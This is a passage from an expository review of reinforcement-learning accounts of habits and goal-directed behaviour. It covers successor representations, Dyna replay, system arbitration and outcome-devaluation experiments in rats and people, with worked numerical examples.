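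Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the state one step later, and so on. Each bracket equals 1 if the learner is in state x at that step and 0 if it isn't. The learner stores the rewards separately. To get the value of a state, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s,x) × R(x)

From state 1, the learner predicts one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5 and none to the others. Only state 5 gives a reward, so V(1) = 1 × 10 = 10. With a γ of 0.9, the visit to state 5 would count for 0.81 because it is two steps away, and V(1) would be 8.1.

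The learner can build M by temporal-difference learning, with visits taking the place of rewards:

M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + α × ([s = x] + γM(s′,x) − M(s,x))

After reward revaluation, the learner has new rewards for states 5 and 6 and the same M. It calculates V(1) = 1 × 1 = 1 and V(2) = 1 × 10 = 10, so it chooses correctly. After transition revaluation, it has updated the rows of M for states 3 and 4, but the row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5, so V(1) remains 10. The learner's values are now inconsistent, because state 1 leads only to state 3, but V(1) is 10 and V(3) is 1.

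*Reward Bases* gives a derivation that helps explain this. If T is the table of one-step transition probabilities and R is the rewards, the values of all the states are R + γTR + γ²T²R + …. This regroups as (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R, where I is the identity matrix and the part in brackets is M. The rewards are separate from M, so the learner can replace them at any time. M contains products of the individual transitions, so changing one link affects every row that leads to it.

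The values of states 1 and 2 under all three methods are as follows. After either change, the correct values are 1 and 10.

| Learner | V(1), V(2) after training | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Model-based | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Successor representation | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 10, 1 |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, confirmed the pattern in simulations of Tolman's mazes. In the latent learning simulation, a learner with a successor representation wandered through a maze, then received a reward in one location without having walked there. Its values immediately gave the shortest route from the start. But when a barrier was put on a familiar path and the learner discovered it only from the neighbouring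 state, the learner would still have walked up to the barrier on its next trip. Changing the learning rate or any other setting could not make it pass, because it lacked the necessary information. Better settings would help only a learner that failed because it learned slowly.

In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) gave simulated learners a harder version of reward revaluation, in which they had to find the new reward themselves. The goal moved after the learners had made 10,000 attempts to reach it on a grid. Those with a successor representation changed their behaviour sharply over a short period, while model-free learners kept adjusting for much longer, partly because their old values led them back to where the goal had been.

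A learner with a successor representation would pass an ordinary devaluation test. Most of the evidence that animals use a full model comes from such tests, so it supports the successor representation equally well. Tests that block a path are more informative. Tolman and Honzik's rats took the longest route as soon as they found the shared stretch blocked, which a learner with only a successor representation could not do.

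### Rewards and paths swapped for people

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested 58 people on the two-path design. Each state was a picture, and participants watched the pictures in sequence over 20 short games. The rewards swapped in eight games, the paths swapped in eight, and nothing changed in four. Before and after the change, participants rated which starting picture they preferred.

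People shifted their preference towards the newly better start after both reward revaluation and transition revaluation. Compared with games in which nothing changed, the shift was 1.33 standard deviations larger after reward revaluation (t = 10.14) and 1.19 larger after transition revaluation (t = 9.05), with standard deviations measured on the differences across people. The shifts after the two kinds of revaluation differed by 0.38 standard deviations (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). People also took longer to respond after transition revaluation.

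A second experiment replaced the ratings with choices. The 88 people included in the analysis moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards, and after each change they made a single choice from the starting room. Compared with the control condition, the odds that they switched to the newly better option were about 22 times as high after reward revaluation and about 10 times as high after transition revaluation.

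None of the three learners in the table would produce these results alone. Model-free learning predicts no adjustment to either change, model-based learning predicts equal adjustment to both, and the successor representation predicts no adjustment to swapped paths. A mixture of model-free and model-based learning would not work either, because it would weaken both adjustments equally. Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of the model-based learner and the successor representation fitted well. If the successor representation contributes 30% of each value, then after transition revaluation

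V(1) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

V(2) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3

The learner prefers state 2, but by 3.6 rather than the 9 it would show after reward revaluation.

People could have partly succeeded on transition revaluation without planning the whole route. Someone who remembers that state 1 leads to state 3 could look one step ahead and use the stored value of state 3, which is already correct. Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019), in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*, show that an improved successor representation could also produce partial success. Their learner tracks which entries of M tend to change together. In training, the expected visits from state 1 and from state 3 rose together, so when the learner finds that state 3 now leads to state 6, it also adjusts its predictions from state 1. This requires a lot of memory. With six states,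 M has 36 entries, and the table of how they vary together has 36 × 36, or 1,296.

People might also just learn new rewards more easily than new paths. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated model-based learner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter needs a change that involves only rewards but that a successor representation learner still fails to adjust to.

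### When a new reward should change a later choice

Policy revaluation is one example of a change in an outcome's value. Suppose a learner stands in a hall with a red door and a blue door. The red door leads to a room with two chests, one empty and one holding 15 coins. The blue door leads to a room with one chest, which holds 30 coins. The learner finds that the blue door is better, and that in the red room it should open the chest with 15 coins.

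The researcher then puts the learner directly in the red room, where it discovers that the empty chest now contains 45 coins. From the hall, it should now choose the red door. A model-based learner does, because the maxₐ in the Bellman equation makes it reconsider what it would do in the red room. But a learner with a successor representation built M while it was opening the other chest. M predicts one visit to the chest with 15 coins after the red door and none to the chest with 45, so the value of the red door is

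1 × 15 + 0 × 45 = 15

The learner keeps choosing the blue door. It has correct information about every reward and every door, but its expected visits depend on its old policy.

Momennejad and colleagues included a policy revaluation in their castle task. The odds that people switched their choice were about half those after reward revaluation, and not reliably different from those after transition revaluation. If people were simply better at learning rewards than paths, policy revaluation should have been about as easy as reward revaluation. The result is good evidence against that explanation, though each person made only one test choice per condition. It is less clear how people learn a successor representation. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed people learn it by temporal-difference learning, without knowing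 whether people do.

Russek and colleagues tried to fix the successor representation by having the learner rebuild M, its matrix of expected future state visits, before every choice, using stored one-step transitions and a record of how it usually acts. This version can find a route around a new barrier, because the rebuilt matrix reflects the changed transition immediately. It still fails policy revaluation, because that record is out of date.

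### Updating values between choices

A learner can also correct its stored values without acting. In 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the Dyna architecture, in which a learner replays its experience between choices. It picks a state and an action it has tried there before, uses its memory or a learned model to supply the reward and next state, and applies the temporal-difference update as if it had just taken that action.

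In the two-path example, V(3) is 1 and V(4) is 10 after either kind of revaluation, while V(1) is still 10 and V(2) is still 1. If the learner replays the step from 1 to 3, the prediction error is 1 − 10 = −9, and with a learning rate of 0.5, V(1) falls to 5.5. Replaying the step from 2 to 4 raises V(2) to 5.5. Replaying each step once more brings V(1) to 3.25 and V(2) to 7.75, so the learner will choose state 2. At the moment of choice it only compares two stored values, as any model-free learner does, but replay has already moved those values toward the new outcome values.

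Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for signs of replay in students. Participants first learned that option A led to a green screen and option B to a blue one. They then chose between A, which immediately paid 2 cents, and B, which immediately paid 1 cent, and nearly always chose A. Next, they started from the coloured screens and learned that choices paid 10 or 25 cents on the blue screen and 1 or 2 cents on the green one. Finally, they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

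In this last phase, participants were paid only for the choice between A and B, so they never reached the blue screen and B still paid less. A model-based learner that accounted for this should keep choosing A. A model-free learner without replay should also keep choosing A, because it has never gone from B to the large payments in one trip. But a learner that replays its experience would have raised the stored value of B while learning about the blue screen, and should switch to B.

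Many participants switched. In some conditions, participants also had to count high-pitched tones. Counting takes up working memory, and Gershman and colleagues expected it to interfere with replay.

| Experiment and condition | Chose B at first | Chose B in the last phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no tone counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1: tones while learning about the screens | 11% | 41% |
| 2: tones while learning, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
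| 2: tones while learning, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3: tones while learning, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3: tones while learning, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4B: no tone counting | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: tones during the last phase | 8% | 48% |

Counting tones while learning about the coloured screens reduced switching, and either more trials or three minutes of quiet piano music offset this reduction. The effect of this rest is the most direct support for replay, because participants received no new information during it. Counting tones during the last phase made no difference. It should have interfered if participants had been planning when they chose, so they seem to have updated their values earlier.

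Participants may instead have planned two steps ahead by mistake, thinking that the later payments still counted. Gershman and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although switching was just as common in experiment 4B, where the instructions stated that second-stage choices did not affect earnings. Three minutes of rest also gives people time to deliberate about which option is better, and the experiment can't distinguish this from automatic replay. The effects are also not large, and the difference between the two conditions in the first experiment was only just statistically significant.

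Other evidence makes replay plausible. While a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that respond to particular places fire in the order of paths the rat has taken. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* concludes from an experiment with 24 people that replay while people are not doing the task helps them replan after rewards change.

Replay matters for devaluation tests because it can update stored values between the change in outcome and the test. Tolman and Gleitman waited two hours after shocking their rats before returning them to the maze, which might have been long enough for this to happen. A rat that avoided the shock box may therefore have been comparing updated values at the junction rather than thinking about the shock. An experimenter could check this by varying the delay or keeping the animal busy during it. If adjustment depends on replay,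 it should be weaker after a short or busy delay.

Russek and colleagues also combined replay with the successor representation in a learner called SR-Dyna. It replays past steps to update its expected visits, each time assuming it will take the best next action given the current rewards. This lets it pass policy revaluation, though in the simulation it replayed 10,000 steps first. The results of their simulations are below, with the model-based learner for comparison.

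| Learner | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna, too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dyna, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Successor representation, no replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, rebuilt before each choice | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
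| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model-based | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With enough replay, Dyna and SR-Dyna pass every test, as the model-based learner does, so no single revaluation test can show that a learner is planning when it acts. The most informative comparison is between ordinary devaluation and a change of path, with and without time for replay. A learner that passes devaluation without time for replay but needs that time to adjust to a new path probably has something like a successor representation.

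### Which system controls the action?

None of this explains why the same animal adjusts to devaluation after a little training but ignores it after a lot. Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has both a model-based and a model-free system, and that the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. The paper linked the model-based system to the prefrontal cortex and the model-free system to the dorsolateral striatum.

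In their theory, each system estimates how valuable an action is and how far off that estimate might be. A model-based system uses experience efficiently, because one discovery about a state can affect the values of all the states that lead to it. A model-free system needs many trips before its values settle, so the model-based system is more reliable early in training. But the model-based system has to calculate a value each time, usually by taking shortcuts, and these introduce errors that more training does not remove.

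A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce the overtraining effect. Suppose the uncertainty of each system after n rewards is

model-free: 10/n

model-based: 1/n + 0.05

where 0.05 is the error from calculation. After 100 rewards, the model-free uncertainty is 0.10 and the model-based uncertainty is 0.06, so the model-based system is in control and the rat responds to devaluation. After 500 rewards, the figures are 0.02 and 0.052, and the model-free system has taken over. Control changes hands at 180 rewards.

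When an experimenter then devalues the food, the model-free system's estimate of the lever's value remains as certain as before, because that certainty comes from long experience with the lever and the rat was away from the lever when the food made it ill. The model-free system therefore retains control, even though its estimate is now wrong. Relying on it was still reasonable, because in ordinary life the value of a familiar food seldom changes without the animal having a chance to act in between.

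The theory also explains why rats stay goal-directed when they learn two actions for two different outcomes. The model-free system has more values to learn from the same amount of experience, so its uncertainty falls more slowly. If damage removes one system, the other has to control the action however uncertain it is, which fits the finding that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum recover their sensitivity to devaluation.

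Other results are harder to explain. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams rewarded rats on ratio and interval schedules at the same rate, but only the interval rats ignored devaluation. A theory based on how much each system has learned does not obviously explain this difference. Iguchi's rats ignored devaluation after two days of training but responded to it after eight, although the model-based system should have its greatest advantage at the start. After two days, that system might not have learned enough to predict the outcome at all.

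The theory can explain the failure to produce habits in people, but perhaps too easily. Working out which button earns which snack is simple for a person, so the error from calculation may be very small. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.05, control becomes habitual after 900 rewards instead of 180, which is more than most laboratory training provides. But unless researchers can measure this error separately, they could explain any failure to find a habit by assuming the error is small enough.

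Gershman and colleagues see their results as evidence that the model-based and model-free systems cooperate, with the first training the second during replay. But replay on its own does not easily explain the effect of overtraining. A rat trained with 500 rewards has as much time to replay its experience after devaluation as a rat trained with 100, so both should adjust, unless practice reduces how much a rat replays.

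Russek and colleagues also point out that Dyna keeps a single set of stored values, which does not explain why damage to the dorsomedial striatum abolishes sensitivity to devaluation while damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum preserves it. They suggest that both regions learn by temporal differences but from different inputs. The dorsolateral striatum would receive only the current state, and the dorsomedial striatum would receive the successor representation. Rats relying on the dorsomedial striatum would then stop pressing for a devalued food without planning. Devaluation experiments cannot show whether this region uses a successor representation or a full model, because the rat would press less with either.

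## Does ignoring devaluation prove that an action is a habit?

If a rat presses less for a devalued food, the food's value must affect its pressing. But Balleine and Dezfouli point out that researchers usually infer habits from the lack of a difference between animals whose food has been devalued and animals whose food has not. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and an animal that really does ignore devaluation may do so for reasons other than habit.

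### What a missing difference can show

Small experiments often miss real effects. Suppose devaluation reduces pressing by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a large effect. With ten rats per group, a conventional test would detect it only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the researchers would find no reliable difference and might conclude that the rats had formed a habit. They would need about 26 rats per group to detect the effect 80% of the time, and about 42 to detect it 95% of the time.

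A larger experiment can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues calculated that with 107 participants, they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of training on devaluation if it explained at least 5.5% of the relevant variation in pressing. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with an effect and without one. A Bayes factor of 0.1 means that the results are ten times as probable without an effect. A high p-value doesn't measure this ratio, because a small or noisy experiment can easily produce one when the effect is real.

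Even when devaluation truly makes no difference, the experimenter still has to check that the food lost its value and that the animal had a chance to learn the food's new value. Weak goal-directed control could also explain the result. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) say the key limitation of devaluation tests is that they can't distinguish a strong habit from poor goal-directed control. Balleine and Dezfouli raise the same problem about rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum. These rats may have trouble retrieving or using what they learned.

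Experiments that interfere with the habit itself provide better evidence. For example, silencing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice adjust to devaluation. Balleine and Dezfouli add evidence from tests in which pressing delivers the devalued food again. In these tests, healthy rats reduce their pressing about as quickly after long training as after moderate training, but rats with damage to the brain regions that support goal-directed control can keep pressing for food they refuse to eat. This suggests that goal-directed control in healthy rats can hold back a habit once the unwanted food appears.

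Habits should also have distinctive features. A peer reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* takes several from Balleine and Dezfouli, including fast execution, movements that vary little, and the joining of several actions into one unit. But speed makes the brain experiments harder to interpret. If a rat finishes a habitual press before it can consider the food, silencing the dorsolateral striatum might restore sensitivity to devaluation simply by giving the rat more time.

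### Stored value or repetition?

The usual computational explanation for a habit is a stored model-free value, which stays high after devaluation because the animal has had no new experience with the lever that would change it.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits do not involve stored values. In a related book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many theories of habit, old and new, hold that an action becomes habitual through repetition, whether or not reward follows. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Thorndike proposed a "law of exercise" of this kind alongside his law of effect. Shenhav summarizes the idea as "repeating an action will lead you to do that more" in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

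The rule for updating the strength of a habit, H, for action a in situation s can be very simple:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α × (c − H(s,a))

Here c is 1 if the animal has just performed the action and 0 if it did something else, and α is the learning rate. The rule resembles the one for model-free values, but it has no reward term. If α is 0.01 and the rat presses at every opportunity, H rises from zero to 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. Devaluing the food has no effect on H, because the rat isn't pressing while the food loses its value.

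Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig simulated rodents choosing between two levers, one of which was more likely to deliver a reward. When the other lever became the better one, simulated animals with little training switched to it, but those with extensive training kept pressing the old lever. The simulation changed which lever was more likely to be rewarded, not the value of the reward, though the learning rule predicts the same persistence after devaluation.

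Repetition alone can't explain why rats on ratio schedules remain more sensitive to devaluation than rats on interval schedules, since the rats on ratio schedules press faster and so should form stronger habits. The theory therefore includes an arbitrator, a mechanism that shifts control between habits and goal-directed choice. According to Watson and colleagues, the arbitrator also lets the theory accommodate experiments in which longer training did not produce habits in people. This makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers can predict in advance which process will take control.

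To distinguish stored values from repetition, an experimenter has to vary how often people choose an option without varying its value. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) did this with shapes worth 1 to 9 points. In each training session, one 5-point shape appeared 30 times with a 3-point shape and 10 times with a 7-point shape, and these numbers were reversed for a second 5-point shape. People who wanted points therefore chose the first shape about three times as often as the second. After every choice they saw the points for both shapes on offer, so they could learn that the two 5-point shapes were worth the same. These two shapes first appeared together after five days of training.

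The 213 people in the analysis tended to choose options they had chosen more often before. Across all test choices, an increase of one standard deviation in an option's relative past frequency raised the odds of choosing it by about 25%. The same increase in relative points raised the odds more than ninefold. Repetition also made choices faster, but did not make people rate the shapes as more likeable.

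Stored values could still explain part of this result. The shape that people chose more often was usually the better of the two on the screen, so a learner that partly judges rewards by comparison with the alternative would come to prefer it. A second task avoided this problem by giving no rewards. Participants followed instructions to choose one figure on 80% of trials and another on 20%. When they later chose freely, they slightly preferred the figures they had chosen more often (p = 0.039), but did not choose them any faster. Nebe and colleagues acknowledge that following instructions may have been rewarding in itself.

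If repetition makes people ignore devaluation, those who show a stronger repetition effect should also adjust less to devaluation. Nebe and colleagues tested this by giving 220 people several habit tasks, including two devaluation tests. Scores based on people's choices hardly correlated across tasks, with no correlation stronger than 0.09 in either direction. The tasks may be too unreliable to reveal a relationship, and the researchers did not repeat them to check. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition made actions feel more automatic but did not make people less sensitive to changes in value. Repetition can apparently influence choice, but there is little direct evidence that it causes people to fail devaluation tests.

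### Several actions as one unit

An animal may also ignore a devalued outcome because it no longer considers each action separately. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, argue that practice joins actions into sequences. The animal still chooses a sequence to reach a goal, but once it starts, it performs each action without checking what the previous one achieved. Similarly, a person might take off their socks when they only meant to take off their shoes.

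A rat working for food presses the lever, enters the food tray, eats, and returns to the lever. With enough practice, entering the tray and pressing again may become a single unit of behavior. The food then arrives in the middle of the unit, where the rat does not evaluate it. If the food loses its value while the rat is away from the lever, the unit keeps its earlier value, and the rat continues to perform it.

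A model-free learner should ignore devaluation wherever the outcome comes in a series of actions. Dezfouli and colleagues predict that an animal will ignore it only if the outcome falls inside a sequence that the animal performs as a unit. If the food is the outcome of the whole sequence, devaluing it should make the animal less likely to start the sequence. Experimenters therefore have to work out where each sequence begins and ends before the test, because otherwise the theory could explain either result.

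Dezfouli and colleagues also predicted that sensitivity to devaluation would return during a long test without rewards. Running actions together saves time, which is useful when food comes quickly but less useful when no food comes, so the rat should go back to considering each action separately.

In one experiment, 20 rats trained to press a lever for sucrose until each had earned about 450 rewards. Over the next three days, all the rats drank sucrose, and half received injections that made them ill. The rats then had ten minutes with the lever, which delivered nothing. In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed at similar rates (p = 0.91). In the last five, the rats with an aversion to sucrose pressed less than the others (p = 0.016). The effect of devaluation differed reliably between the two halves of the test (p = 0.026).

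Goal-directed rats usually show the opposite pattern, in which the effect of devaluation fades during the test. The full pattern is also better evidence than the first five minutes alone, because with ten rats per group, the lack of a difference in those minutes is compatible with a true difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. The later change suggests that the rats already knew about the sucrose but were not yet acting on it.

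The change does not prove that sequences had broken down. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the absence of sucrose might have made the chamber seem like a different place, or made the rats treat their surroundings as less predictable. Either could have restored goal-directed control. The experiment also did not control for general effects of illness, because the comparison rats had received harmless injections and never been ill.

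A study by Sean Ostlund and colleagues, described by Balleine and Dezfouli, provides more direct evidence. The researchers separated lever presses after which rats went straight to the food tray from presses without a visit. Devaluation reduced the presses without a visit more, so press-and-visit sequences made up a larger share of the rats' behaviour on the lever for the devalued food.

The sequence theory also explains why training with two actions for two outcomes protects rats from forming habits. If a rat sometimes goes from the food tray to the left lever and sometimes to the right one, the same press does not always follow a tray visit, so the two should not become a unit. An experimenter could test this by making the rat alternate strictly between the levers. If fixed sequences cause insensitivity to devaluation, this should weaken the protection.

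### Planning for the wrong situation

Even an animal that plans every action may keep pressing a lever for devalued food if it thinks the food is bad only in another situation. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allen and Daw (2022) built a learner that sorts its experiences into situations. It applies what it learned in one situation only when it infers that it is in that situation. The learner might learn that food is good when the lever is present and bad during the sessions that paired the food with illness. When the lever returns, the learner treats the food as good again.

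Suppose, for example, that food is worth 10 in the training situation and −10 in the illness situation. If the animal thinks there is a 90% chance that it is back in the training situation, the value of getting food is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

so it presses. If it thinks the chance is only 40%, the value is −2, and it stops. In both cases, the animal represents the outcome and acts on the value it expects the outcome to have.

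In simulations by Garrett and colleagues, a learner that used only model-based planning ignored devaluation after overtraining but still rejected the food in a separate consumption test. A consumption test can therefore show that an animal dislikes the food in the test, but it can't show that the animal expects to dislike food earned from the lever.

An experimenter could distinguish this kind of mistake from a habit by adding a cue from the illness sessions, such as a smell, to the chamber with the lever. An animal that had linked the illness to a different situation should now press less. Reminding the animal that the food is bad should not, by itself, change a stored value or a repeated response. Any smell associated with illness might reduce pressing, so a suitable comparison would be a smell from sessions in which a different food made the animal ill.

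Some evidence seems to count against this explanation. Rats are more likely to ignore devaluation if they were made ill in the training chamber, where they should find it harder to treat training and illness as different situations. However, experimenters remove the lever during devaluation, and rats might recognize from its absence alone that the situation has changed.

### Not knowing what the action earns

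An agent can want the right outcome and still not know how to get it. Suppose one lever earns pellets and another earns sucrose, each worth 10, but a rat thinks either lever is equally likely to produce either food. If the pellets become worthless, the rat expects both levers to be worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

A goal-directed rat has no reason to press one lever more than the other, so a researcher who only compares the two levers would find no effect of devaluation. But the value of pressing has halved for both levers, so the rat should press both less than before, while a rat pressing from habit should press both as much as before. Illness or a full stomach could also reduce pressing on both levers, so the researcher would need a comparison group given the same treatment with a food that neither lever had earned.

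Practice should also strengthen a habit and make ignorance of the outcome less likely, so ignorance is the more likely reason why Iguchi's rats ignored devaluation after only two days. Still, Rafei and colleagues found that people may not remember the outcomes even after long training.

People can report what they think each action earns. For example, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues asked participants to place each pattern on a scale between the two outcomes. This check is useful, but someone who answers correctly when given time can still confuse the outcomes when pressing quickly.

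After rats have stopped pressing, an experimenter can give them one of the foods for free. Balleine and Dezfouli report that the rats then resume the action associated with that food, even if the food has lost its value. The test can therefore show that rats associate a food with an action whether or not they want the food, but this association is not necessarily knowledge that the action produces the food. When each food had regularly come just before the other action during training, giving it for free brought back that other action instead of the one that had earned it.

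### Does planning in another task predict the result?

If people fail devaluation tests because they rely on model-free learning, they should also show more of it in other tasks. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task, which they developed to measure model-free and model-based learning separately. In a simple version, people choose between options A and B. Option A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Each screen sometimes gives a reward, and its chance of doing so changes slowly.

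Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly reaches the blue screen, and receives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A led to a reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B is more likely to lead to the blue screen.

| What happened on the last choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
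| Unusual screen, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

The model-free score measures how much a reward makes someone repeat their last choice. The model-based score measures how much this effect depends on whether they reached the usual or the unusual screen. Most groups of people show some of both.

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave men both a two-step task and a devaluation test with chocolate milk and tomato juice. Men who were more model-based in the two-step task adjusted more to devaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But only 13 men completed both tasks well enough for the analysis, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.9. The model-free score did not predict adjustment to devaluation.

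Gillan and colleagues tested the relationship in two larger online experiments. In the first, 90 people played two versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so they could not keep any more of those coins. They then had ten chances to respond for each kind without seeing the results. Each person's score was the number of responses for the valuable coins minus the number for the worthless ones.

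People whose model-based score was one standard deviation higher scored 1.26 points higher on this devaluation measure (p = 0.004). The model-free score did not reliably predict it (p = 0.67). However, the colour of the screen's border showed which coins were available, so people could have avoided the worthless coins without using anything they had learned about the choices. In the second experiment, 95 people chose between an option that usually led to gold coins and one that usually led to silver. Again, the model-based score predicted who adjusted to the devaluation (p = 0.0002) and the model-free score did not (p = 0.70).

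These results suggest that people who ignored devaluation were planning less, and provide no evidence that they had stronger model-free learning. This supports the warning that a failed devaluation test may reflect poor goal-directed control. The results don't rule out that model-free learning produces habits, because the chances of reward keep changing in the two-step task, which may prevent people from forming habits.

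General ability might also explain why the two scores are related. Nebe and colleagues found that people with better working memory were more model-based in a version of the two-step task (correlation about 0.41). Better working memory could also help people remember which outcome has lost its value. Gillan and colleagues found that their result remained when they controlled for how often people had failed a test of the instructions, but people who understand the instructions equally well can still differ in working memory.

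Action sequences can make someone look model-free too. In Dezfouli and colleagues' version, 15 people made a second choice after reaching a screen. After a pair of choices earned a reward, people who repeated the first choice also tended to repeat the second, even on a different screen where it was no longer appropriate, and they responded faster when they did. Someone who repeats a rewarded pair of choices will repeat the first choice even if the reward followed an unusual screen, as a model-free learner would. Action sequences cannot explain Gillan and colleagues' results, because their participants had no second choice to make.

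An animal may also fail to plan in this task because it does not yet know that there are two steps. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that at first repeated the action that came just before a reward, even when they were back at the first step and the action belonged to the second. With more training, they learned to repeat the first-step action that had led to the reward. A researcher who assumed that the rats understood the task from the start could have mistaken their early ignorance for an inability to plan.

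## Does responding to devaluation prove that an agent is pursuing a goal?

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes outcome devaluation as the traditional "gold-standard" test of whether an animal predicts the specific outcomes of its actions. An animal that passes must be sensitive in some way to the outcome's current value, but it may pass without predicting what its action leads to. If it has been pressing a lever for food, devaluing the food may have made the lever itself unattractive, or the animal may have learned from earlier changes in value how to respond to this one.

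### When the lever loses its appeal

In 1975, Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla gave rats food after a signal, whatever the rats did. They then devalued the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with high-speed spinning, which makes rats ill. Both treatments made the rats respond less to the signal. Their behaviour had never earned the food, so they could not have been using knowledge of what it earned. More likely, the signal reminded them of a food they no longer wanted. The rats responded almost as much as before to a second signal, which had been followed by the first signal but never by food, so illness or fullness had not simply made them less active.

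Extended training does not always remove sensitivity to devaluation. When a lever enters the chamber just before food arrives, some rats (goal-trackers) go to the food cup, while others (sign-trackers) approach the lever. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that goal-trackers still responded to devaluation after extended training, contrary to the prediction it tested. Earlier studies had found that sign-trackers ignored devaluation.

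Researchers sometimes treat passing a devaluation test as proof of a goal, even in Pavlovian experiments. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* calls rats' visits to the food cup goal-directed. In that study, researchers gave some rats an aversion to sugar pellets, then tested whether they still approached the cup. This can show that the approach depends on the value of sugar, but not that the rats approached in order to get sugar, because the pellets came whether they approached or not.

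The same process could reduce lever pressing. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes a brain model in which seeing a lever reminds the animal of the food it earned and what that food is worth to the animal now. This value influences which goal the animal selects. Donahoe and colleagues had proposed something similar within a stimulus-response theory, which does not need a goal. Either account can explain why a rat presses less on the lever that earned a devalued food, even when another lever is available.

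In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues tested whether rats respond less after devaluation only because the object they act on has become less attractive. They trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. If the pole had merely become less attractive, they should have pushed it less in both directions. A rat may still stand in a different place for each push and come to avoid one of those places, but a single pole leaves much less room for this kind of explanation than two separate levers do.

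Brain damage provides further evidence that the two effects differ. Mannella and colleagues cite a study in which damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, stopped devaluation from reducing rats' Pavlovian responses. The rats could still choose between levers according to the current value of the food each one delivered, so at least some of their adjustment on the levers must have come from another process.

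Fullness alone can make a rat press less, so a fall in total pressing is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than a change in which action the rat chooses. In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, rats learned to press two levers for different foods and later practised pressing both for a third food. Eating their fill of one of the original foods still sharply reduced their total pressing.

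### Learning a rule for each change

An animal can also learn what to do after each change in value if the same changes keep happening. Akam and colleagues showed this in simulations of the two-step task, in which a planner typically switches options after a reward that followed an unusual transition. In their simplified version, option A leads to a red state 80% of the time and a blue state 20% of the time, and option B does the reverse. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

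Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" learner treats the result of the last trial as part of its current situation. It learns which option to choose in each of four situations by ordinary model-free reinforcement, without planning.

| Result of the last trial | Learned choice |
|---|---|
| Red, reward | A |
| Red, no reward | B |
| Blue, reward | B |
| Blue, no reward | A |

These are four stimulus-response habits, and the learner can keep them when the better state changes. Yet if it chooses A, unexpectedly reaches blue and gets a reward, it chooses B next, as a planner would. It also gets more reward than simpler model-free learners, so training an animal or program for reward favors these habits.

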